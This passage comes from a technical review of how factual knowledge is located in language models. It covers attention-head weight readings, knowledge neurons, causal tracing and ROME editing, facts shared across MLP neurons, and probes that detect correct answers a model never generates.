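Llama 3.1 8B translates into Spanish slightly better without the 54 heads, so it must have another way of translating. Removing heads also sometimes lowered accuracy on the control tasks. In the same model, removing 150 heads for first letters reduced average control accuracy from 0.96 to 0.67.

Even when accuracy drops to zero, the result applies only to the kind of request tested. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Gemma-4-26B had to match items by the relation they show. Switching off three heads reduced the accuracy of its direct answers from 100% to 50%, which is chance. With those heads still off, it scored 100% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Elhelo and Geva used one prompt format per relation, so Pythia 12B might still be able to produce some capitals through intermediate steps.

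### From a relation to a single fact

These tests show that heads implement relations, but not that the reading for one pair predicts the model's answer for that pair, because a relation score is an average over a list of pairs. With k = 10, the invented head above gets France, Egypt and Bulgaria right when read from its weights, so it scores 0.6. Suppose that in a running model it promotes the capitals of Bulgaria, Chile and Japan. It scores 0.6 again, but the weights and the behaviour agree on only one country out of five. If every head got the same score both ways like this, the correlation across heads would be 1. Real heads are probably much more consistent, but we can't work out how much more from a correlation of 0.85 between averages.

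The removal test can't settle this either, because accuracy in Pythia 12B fell to zero for all countries, whether their capitals had ranked first or 300th.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best head for capitals ranks the correct one in its top 25 for about 22 of the 45 countries, while the model completes about 40 correctly. That head alone therefore misses at least 18 facts that the model can state. Combining heads would help, but some heads suppress capitals. MAPS finds these by looking for the target among the lowest scores in a row. In GPT-2 xl, it finds 60 heads that promote capitals and 19 that suppress them. Adding up their effects would require α for each head, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

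A hit also doesn't identify the answer, because if "Paris" is in the top 25, so are 24 other tokens, and the experimenter already knew which one to look for. Elhelo and Geva have a variant that doesn't need a list of pairs. It takes the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head stretches most, finds the top five outputs for each, and uses GPT-4o to describe the pattern. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In most of the others, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see.

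Large entries in such tables can be wrong. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, gives an example from the direct path between a model's embedding and its output, which skips the heads. For the token "IN", the largest weight on this path promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes the model's predictions worse. The Thread attributes this to interference, in which the model packs many associations into the same numbers and some pairs get a high score as a side effect. A head's W_VO is also a compressed matrix, so M may well contain similar entries. They can make a lookup of one pair wrong, but a relation score is fairly robust to them because it averages over a list of pairs.

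Facts that change over time don't fit into a fixed table. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* describes an experiment with prompts that differ only in the year, such as prompts about a footballer's club in 2010 and 2020. The researchers copied the hidden state at the player's name from one prompt's run into the other's. This raised the score of the club for the year in the source prompt and lowered the score of the club for the other year, while the scores of the player's remaining clubs changed little. The state at the name was specific to the year, whereas a token's row in M is the same for every year.

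Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on the same facts in six languages. They found that it tends to recall a fact in English and then translate it, but often fails to engage the English recall process sufficiently when prompted in other languages. A head's score for "Thailand" in English would be the same whether or not the model uses that head to answer a question in Japanese.

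### Names with several tokens

Like DESCRIBE, MAPS has no single embedding to look up for a name that spans several tokens, so the researchers kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens. This left 45 countries for Llama 3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia. The restriction is much more serious for people, companies and books, because most of their names need several tokens.

The heads seem to work for longer names too. Elhelo and Geva took the scores they had computed from single-token countries and compared them with the heads' outputs for 30 countries with longer names. In Pythia 12B, the name-only correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for single-token names. Across three models and 11 relations, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below the single-token figure in 53 of 64 comparisons. A head found through France and Egypt therefore probably also handles a country with a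 longer name, although MAPS still can't return a reading for that country.

### Attention patterns and connections between heads

Newer work tries to cover what MAPS leaves out, starting with where a head attends, which matters a lot for recall. In the experiments with years, changing the relation in a prompt changed which heads drew on the subject. The researchers selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed what those heads took from the subject. This changed 52–67% of the correct predictions, compared with 8–12% for random heads with similar contributions. However, the researchers found these heads by running prompts.

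*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits an attention head's query and key weights into small units and pairs those that match strongly. For one pair, the researchers then ran the model on the sentence "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked" and removed the query unit, and the head's attention shifted sharply to the first token. They describe this as a single selected case, so it shows that such readings can be right, but not how often they are.

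Other researchers use weights to find which heads work together. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure the overlap between the directions one head writes to and those a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, each head uses 64 directions out of 768, so the measure runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. The highest-scoring pairs include connections that earlier studies had found by running prompts. The measure helps trace how information moves through a model, but it doesn't identify any facts.

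In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small models on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, removed their embedding and output matrices, and had Claude Opus 5.5 read the remaining weights without running them. M can't be computed without the removed matrices. In all 15 runs, Claude still named the head that copies repeated text. It also named some heads that barely do so. It never found the Python model's strongest head for attending to the previous character, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer. When asked what language each model had learned, it answered "English" every time. In the study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had named the language correctly in all six attempts, but that study used different networks and didn't control for guessing.

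The head may also not be the right unit to read. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the attention weights of a small model into components without assuming that each belongs to one head. Some of the value components it examines are spread over several heads. If relations in larger models are spread out in the same way, each head might contain too little of a relation to reach the 15% threshold, and MAPS would miss it.

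## Storage: whether the weights found are where the fact is kept

Elhelo and Geva's removal tests show that Pythia 12B needs certain attention heads to name capitals, but a model can need a component without keeping the facts in it. Lookups in MLP weights raise the same problem. To conclude that such a lookup reads a fact from the place where the model keeps it, we have to accept four premises:

1. The model keeps its facts in MLP weights.
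2. Each fact has a stable address, a small set of weights that is the same however someone asks for the fact.
3. The content at that address is readable as tokens, such as "Paris".
4. The model uses that content when it answers.

The "capital → Paris" neuron in *LARQL* shows where Gemma keeps the capital of France only if all four hold. There is good evidence that MLP layers matter for recall. The evidence that facts have fixed locations is much weaker, and facts that share neurons may be impossible to read one neuron at a time.

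### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". If n is the neuron's normal activation and P(t) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is t, the score is

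score = n · ∫₀¹ P′(αn) dα = P(n) − P(0)

So the score is how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the researchers switched off that neuron alone. They approximated the integral in 20 steps and kept neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the best one. They repeated this for about nine wordings of each fact and discarded neurons that met the threshold for too few wordings.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in the model. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the last filter until each relation averaged between two and five neurons. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared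 with 1.23 for two facts with the same relation.

The method can't test the first two premises, though, because it assumes them. It scores only MLP neurons, so it could never find a fact in an attention head. It also throws out neurons that matter for only some wordings, so the remaining neurons will look stable across wordings. Since the correct answer kept about 71% of its probability without these neurons, other parts of the model must contribute a good deal.

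The researchers also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding the new one's. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a different approach and began with hidden states. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

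1. A clean run, in which the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. A corrupted run, in which they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. A second corrupted run, in which they put back one of the saved states and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that MLP layers contribute most to enriching the subject's representation.

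Tracing locates states in a particular run, so the researchers needed another step to connect them to weights. They treated the output matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key for the Space Needle is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random opening texts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. They then changed the matrix so that the Space Needle's key k* produces v*:

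new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*, because the fraction cancels. For any other key k, the change is proportional to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small for most unrelated subjects. C describes how keys usually vary in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other associations. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts. They scored each method out of 100 on whether the model found the new answer more likely than the old one, whether this held for paraphrases, and whether similar subjects kept their own answers. ROME scored 89.2, while the knowledge-neuron method scored 35.6, not much better than the unedited model's 30.5. ROME's edits worked best in middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had also found the largest effects. The researchers took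 this match as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts.

Dai and colleagues, by contrast, found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers. The two studies used different models, and their results also come from different positions in the input. Dai and colleagues looked at the blank where the answer belongs, while Meng and colleagues found their main effect at the subject. Neither result rules out storage in attention, and Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose weights already contained some of the mappings. We can therefore accept that MLP weights hold much of what a model needs for recall, but not that they hold all of it.

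### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

The match between tracing and editing holds on average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and found that many had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor edit. If an edit works by overwriting a fact where it is stored, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places in layer 6.

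A stronger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more to predict, but tracing still added no more than 3.2 percentage points.

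Tracing has a reasonable defence. Hase and colleagues credit it with showing the importance of the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case an editor doesn't need to find where the fact is already stored. Tracing may thus identify the part of the model where recall usually happens without identifying the layer that holds a particular fact. That is enough for editing a fact but not for looking one up, since a lookup has to find the weights that already hold it.

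### Neurons that change with the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the idea of a stable address directly. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact, without discarding those that appeared only once, and measured the overlap:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording ÷ all neurons found

Suppose three wordings lead to neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}. Of the eight distinct neurons, only A appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/8, or 0.125.

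In Llama 3 8B, three search methods agreed in classing 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on where the researchers set the threshold, but the underlying scores are low for all facts. Even the facts classed as consistent in Llama 3 averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

They then erased inconsistent facts from Llama 3 by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The first two scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so an increase means the erasure damaged the model.

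| Neurons erased | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those found for one wording | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing every neuron found for any wording worked on more wordings but seriously damaged the model.

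All three search methods rely on gradients, and Meng and colleagues found a method of this kind less informative than causal tracing, so some of the inconsistency may be measurement error. But error alone wouldn't easily explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.04, which shows that the neurons have more influence on the wording used to find them.

Chen and colleagues still regard knowledge neurons as the most natural unit to study and the easiest to check. The last row of the table supports them, because some neurons evidently matter across wordings. They propose that neurons belong to a query and that attention selects which ones become active. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of that query's own neurons fell considerably, while those of neurons for other wordings changed little.

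DESCRIBE would not show any of this, because it takes only a name as input, not a question. Its output is stable because of how it searches, so that stability is not evidence that the model stores the fact in a fixed place.

### The same tools edit grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether the patterns in MLP weights are facts. They applied the knowledge-neuron search to "this", "that", "these" and "those" in BERT, and found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. The search returned the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Switching it off made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely.

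It also made "scattered" less likely. That word can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a strict grammatical rule. In the researchers' tests of agreement between determiners and nouns, switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

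ROME's edits succeeded in 96–100% of cases on the exact association they targeted in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but they often failed to carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", yet still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Completions of reversed statements like this agreed with the edit in only 24–34% of cases. After edits to a person's field of work, the models gave the matching occupation in 52–58% of cases, for example "linguist" after a change from philosophy to linguistics. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

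Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem with reversed statements. They hold that a model stores the link from the Space Needle to Seattle separately from the link from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. On this view, the reversal test shows that a stored association is narrow, not that it is missing. That isn't a serious problem for a lookup that reports a link in one direction. The failures with matching occupations are a bigger problem, because anyone who reads "field of work → linguistics" from a model will expect it to call the person a linguist. Even so, these tests measure how well an edit carries over to related statements, and training may have stored the original fact in several forms that the edit didn't touch.

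Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, but reject their suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help people change its behaviour. They expect this understanding to help once researchers study attention and MLP layers together.

### Several facts in the same neurons

A layer can also store facts in a form that nobody can read one neuron at a time. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analyse MLPs as associative memories, the simplest of which is a matrix with one term for each fact:

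W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each k is the pattern that represents a subject, and each v is a vector that promotes the answer. Here is a small invented memory in which four countries share four neurons. The table gives the activation of each neuron for each country (in a gated layer, activations can be negative):

| Country | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
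| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Egypt | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chile | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

We get a neuron's output weights by dividing its column by 4 and replacing each country with its capital. For each unit of activation, neuron 2 adds ¼ to the scores of Paris and Cairo and subtracts ¼ from those of Tokyo and Santiago. When the input is France, all four neurons have activation 1. Paris scores ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, and Tokyo scores ¼ − ¼ + ¼ − ¼ = 0, as do Cairo and Santiago. The memory gets the other three countries right in the same way.

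No neuron stands for a single fact, however. Neuron 1 promotes all four capitals equally, and neuron 4 promotes Paris and Santiago equally. A tool that lists one top token per neuron could report "Santiago" for France. Ablating any one neuron leaves all four answers unchanged, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Without neuron 2, for example, Paris still scores ¾ for France and no other capital scores more than ¼.

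The memory can also hold a fifth fact. We can give Bulgaria the activations (1, 1, 1, −1) and add Sofia to the output weights in the same way. Bulgaria's pattern overlaps with France's, so Sofia scores ½ when the input is France. Paris still scores highest, with 1, and all five countries still get the right capital, but Paris's lead has shrunk from 1 to ½. Garcia and colleagues call the contribution of the correct fact the signal and the interference from other facts cross-talk.

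Sharing neurons like this saves a lot of parameters. Garcia and colleagues prove that, if the embeddings are evenly spread, an MLP can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. The logarithm reflects the information in each fact, since picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits. If every fact in Gemma 3 4B had its own neuron, each would take 7,680 weights to store perhaps 20 bits, and the model could hold only about 348,000 facts.

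Their most efficient construction needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier one to store the same number of facts. It still needs about 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained in the usual way, so training produces more compact solutions than the researchers can yet construct. They also put fact-storing MLPs into a one-layer transformer, where attention passes on a slightly distorted key. Recall became reliable only when the correct answer's lead over the others was well above zero.

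A further experiment changed a one-layer model's facts about authors and books by replacing its whole MLP with one that stored the revised set. With 10% of the facts changed, this scored 0.999 on a combined measure of editing quality, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. An MLP can hold a set of facts without a separate neuron for each one. The experiments don't show that large pretrained models, which have many layers, organise their facts this way.

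Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any MLP can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of examples. The derivation works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, whether or not they represent facts, so it doesn't show that trained MLPs contain lists of facts.

We can still read the invented memory if we use the whole matrix. Feeding in France's four activations and adding up the outputs gives Paris. DESCRIBE instead shows the top token of each neuron separately, so shared storage is a serious problem for it. MAPS reads an attention head's whole matrix and doesn't depend on single neurons in this way. To read a real MLP as a whole, we would need the activations the model produces for France.

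### Why a successful edit does not show where a fact was

Suppose layer 16 of a model adds 3 to the score of Paris whenever the subject is France, and a researcher edits layer 6 so that it adds 5 to the score of Lyon. The model now outputs "Lyon", although the weights that promote Paris are unchanged and still active. The edit shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but not that it ever stored the original fact.

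Hase and colleagues suggest that this kind of overriding explains their results. An edit to one layer can outweigh the contributions of several earlier or later layers. ROME worked well at eight of the nine layers they tested, so if a successful edit proved storage, nearly every fact would have to be stored in all eight. Hochman and colleagues did find some redundancy in models, but edits also succeed when there is nothing to overwrite. Hay's edit, for example, gave Atlantis a capital, though the model had presumably never stored one.

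Garcia and colleagues' replacement experiment is different because they had put the facts into the MLP themselves and knew where they were. For a pretrained model, switching off existing neurons is a more relevant test than adding new content. The 29% drop that Dai and colleagues measured is evidence that the model was already using those neurons. It doesn't show what they contain, since a neuron could matter for recognising Ireland rather than for linking Ireland to Dublin.

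### Which premises a lookup needs

A lookup doesn't require all facts to be in MLP weights, because researchers can also search attention heads. It also doesn't require each fact to be stored in only one place. If Gemma stores the link between France and Paris in three places, finding one is enough to report the fact correctly. But if the place depends on the wording of the prompt, the neuron that the lookup finds may affect only some of the model's answers.

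The other two premises are harder to give up. The content must be readable in the unit the tool examines, which is an individual neuron for DESCRIBE and a whole matrix for MAPS. The model must also use that content in at least one context, or the result is a false lookup.

Showing that a model does *not* contain a fact is much harder than showing that it does, because it requires searching every component that could store the fact and being able to read it even if it shares neurons with many others. Deleting a fact is similarly hard, because a copy elsewhere in the model could still produce the answer.

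## Internal knowledge: correct answers that are never generated

Searching a model's weights for a fact requires finding the component that holds it. Reading hidden states avoids part of this search, because researchers run the model on a short text and read a vector that already combines the contributions of attention heads and MLP layers. These readings sometimes favour the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, or never gives the correct one in 1,000 attempts. But many of them depend on a trained probe, so it can be unclear how much of the knowledge comes from the model and how much from the probe.

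### How much a model knows about an entity

The entity probe that Gottesman and Geva built, called KEEN, turns the hidden state z at the end of an entity's name into a predicted accuracy:

prediction = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·z))

Training sets the vector θ so that the prediction comes close to the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. For example, Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for Washington was 0.67. The researchers used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities left out of training.

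The KEEN probe picks up more than how famous a subject is. Its predictions correlate with a model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while Wikipedia page views correlate at no more than 0.32. When the researchers trained the probe to predict how much of a model-written biography would be correct, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.77.

Even at the best figure for questions, 0.68, the probe accounts for less than half of the variation between entities (0.68² is about 0.46). A single score per entity also doesn't show which facts the model has.

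### Reading one attribute from a hidden state

Linear relation decoding reads a particular attribute, such as the instrument a musician plays. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* approximates everything the model does between the subject and the answer with a single formula:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's name, and o is the final state from which the model predicts its next word. The matrix W describes how a small change in s would change o. It is the average of the model's own derivatives over eight examples of the relation, and b is calculated from the same examples. The number β corrects the size of the result. Applying the output matrix to the estimated o gives a score for every token, so no candidate answers are needed.

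For almost half of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, the formula's top token matched the model's more than 60% of the time, but the formula failed almost completely for company chief executives. The researchers tested only facts that GPT-J completes correctly, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 facts in the factual relations. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rates what the formula returns when the model is wrong or has no answer.

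The formula also passes a causal test for many relations. The researchers used it in reverse to calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model would output that he plays the guitar. On selected relations, such changes worked about as well as copying in the state of an actual guitarist.

To see whether the method can find a correct answer behind a false one, the researchers baited GPT-J with 11,891 prompts of each of two types. One stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The other stated it once and added "Repeat exactly". The researchers applied the formula to the last mention of the subject:

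| Prompt | Correct answer ranked first by the model | Ranked first by the formula | In the model's top three | In the formula's top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Falsehood and "Repeat exactly" | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

GPT-J answers every one of these prompts correctly without the bait, so the researchers knew what the lookup should find. That makes the prompts a good test of the lookup, but not evidence of facts that the model never states. Also, a model that repeats "Oslo" after "Repeat exactly" is just following the instruction.

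*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more examples per relation and found that subject states linearly encode the answers' output embeddings, which the earlier work had not found. At the best layers, the average of 1/rank for the correct answer (1 if it always ranks first, 0.5 if it always ranks second) was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. The maps did much better than always guessing a relation's most common answer. However, the maps were trained on other facts of the same kind, so they could have learned something from those facts that isn't in the hidden state.

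### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by comparing answers. They take a question, a set of correct answers (different ways of writing the same one count separately) and a set of plausible wrong answers, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and we have two correct and three wrong answers. These scores are invented:

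| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The city of Paris | Yes | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Lyon | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marseille | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| London | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Under the external score, "Paris" scores above Marseille and London, and "The city of Paris" scores above none of the wrong answers, so K = 2/6, or 0.33. Under the internal score, "Paris" scores above all three wrong answers and "The city of Paris" scores above two, so K = 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is (5/6)/(2/6) − 1, or 150%. Perfect knowledge would require all six pairs to be in the right order.

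A higher K doesn't always mean a better top answer. The order Paris, Lyon, Marseille, London, "The city of Paris" gives K = 3/6, while Lyon, Paris, "The city of Paris", Marseille, London gives 4/6, although its top answer is wrong. (Gekhman and colleagues use the same two orders as an example but print 3/10 and 4/10, which doesn't fit their definition.)

An *external* score uses only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tested three: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. An *internal* score can also use hidden states. The researchers say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher K than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

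### The experiment with 1,000 answers per question

The main study used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its roughly 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more at random. Another language model marked the answers against Wikidata. The reference answer was missing from the generated answers for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

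The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after the question and one proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, pairing the model's correct answer to each with a wrong answer they got by sampling from the model more randomly. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, because otherwise the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer at all instead of which answer is correct.

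The probe gave a higher K than all three external scores for every model and every relation. The relative gap over the best external score averaged 40% (14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma). In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for the larger Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. The best external score always came from prompting the model to check an answer. Part of the difference between what a model generates and what it can recognise can therefore be detected without a probe.

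One of the questions to Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 in question is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Model's own check | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
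| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first. The probe's scores are meant to be probabilities that an answer is correct, yet all six are below 0.5. If we used them to judge each answer separately, we would reject both correct ones. K measures only the order of the answers, so it doesn't show whether a single score is high enough to trust.

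For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or roughly one in six of those without a correct sample. The figure is 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%. With 100 wrong answers, a random ranking would put the correct one first about 1% of the time.

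An answer that was never generated could still appear with more sampling, since an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The definition averages K over all wordings of a question, but the researchers tested only one wording of each because the experiment already needed a lot of computation. A model that never says "Volvo Buses" in answer to this question might still complete a sentence about the bus correctly, and Calderon and colleagues look for hidden knowledge in that kind of behaviour.

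### Correct answers among the likely tokens

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for unspoken answers without training a probe. They give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure is

Hits@k = (questions with a match among the k most probable tokens) ÷ (all questions)

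On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B scores 17.2% at k = 1. The paper's text gives 57.9% at k = 5, but its detailed results are lower, at 48.3% for the most popular entities and less for the others. At k = 100, the score for popular entities is 90.5%.

These figures probably overstate what the models know. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "ing" would count for "Springfield". Even at k = 1, Llama scores 17.2%, though at most 9.8% of its actual answers are correct in any popularity group. Qwen2 1.5B reaches 75.3% at k = 100 on popular entities but answers only 1.2% of the questions correctly. Tao and colleagues don't report how often an unrelated name would match by chance, so we can't tell how much of the 75.3% is knowledge. A list of 100 tokens could also include the beginnings of most US state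 capitals, whichever state the question is about.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it requires complete answers. The original prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure". The researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list, took the most probable remaining token and let the model continue. Accuracy on popular DBpedia entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. So Llama 3 70B had stored a good number of correct answers that it did not originally generate, though some of the new ones may be lucky guesses.

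### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

A probe trained on labelled answers can score well without reading a stored fact. It may have learned the facts from its training examples, or it may have learned general patterns that make an answer plausible, for example that a book with a Finnish title probably has an author with a Finnish name.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The difference between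 the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost anything. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' choice of a linear probe, although a linear probe still gets 71.2% of the random labels right.

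*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether this accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe looked the least selective of those compared on the random-label test, but the most selective by the paper's other measure. A probe can memorise labels only if the model's hidden states make words easy to tell apart, so the random-label result also depends on the model.

Trained prompts have a similar problem. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) replaced the words of a prompt with a few trained vectors, which raised BERT's accuracy on a set of facts from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. They then trained such prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no facts, and still got some correct answers, mostly from a prompt that always produced the relation's most common answer. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on other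 facts, got 24.6% of the test facts right without using a language model. It got 62.0% right for manufacturers, because names such as "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer.

Zhong and colleagues divided the facts into easy ones, which at least one of their controls could predict from the training examples, and hard ones. Their trained prompts beat handwritten ones by 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts and by 8.7 points on the hard ones. Better prompts therefore seem to bring out more of what BERT knows, but much less than the overall score suggests.

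Gekhman and colleagues have good evidence that their probe doesn't rely on memorisation. They kept the subjects and objects of the training facts out of the test facts, so learning who married whom in one set doesn't help with the other. They also trained classifiers on only the text of the questions and answers, using either word counts or averaged token embeddings. On a balanced test, where guessing gets 50%, these classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%, while the probe on hidden states scored 64.0%. A random-label test would add little, because a probe can't memorise labels for names it has never seen.

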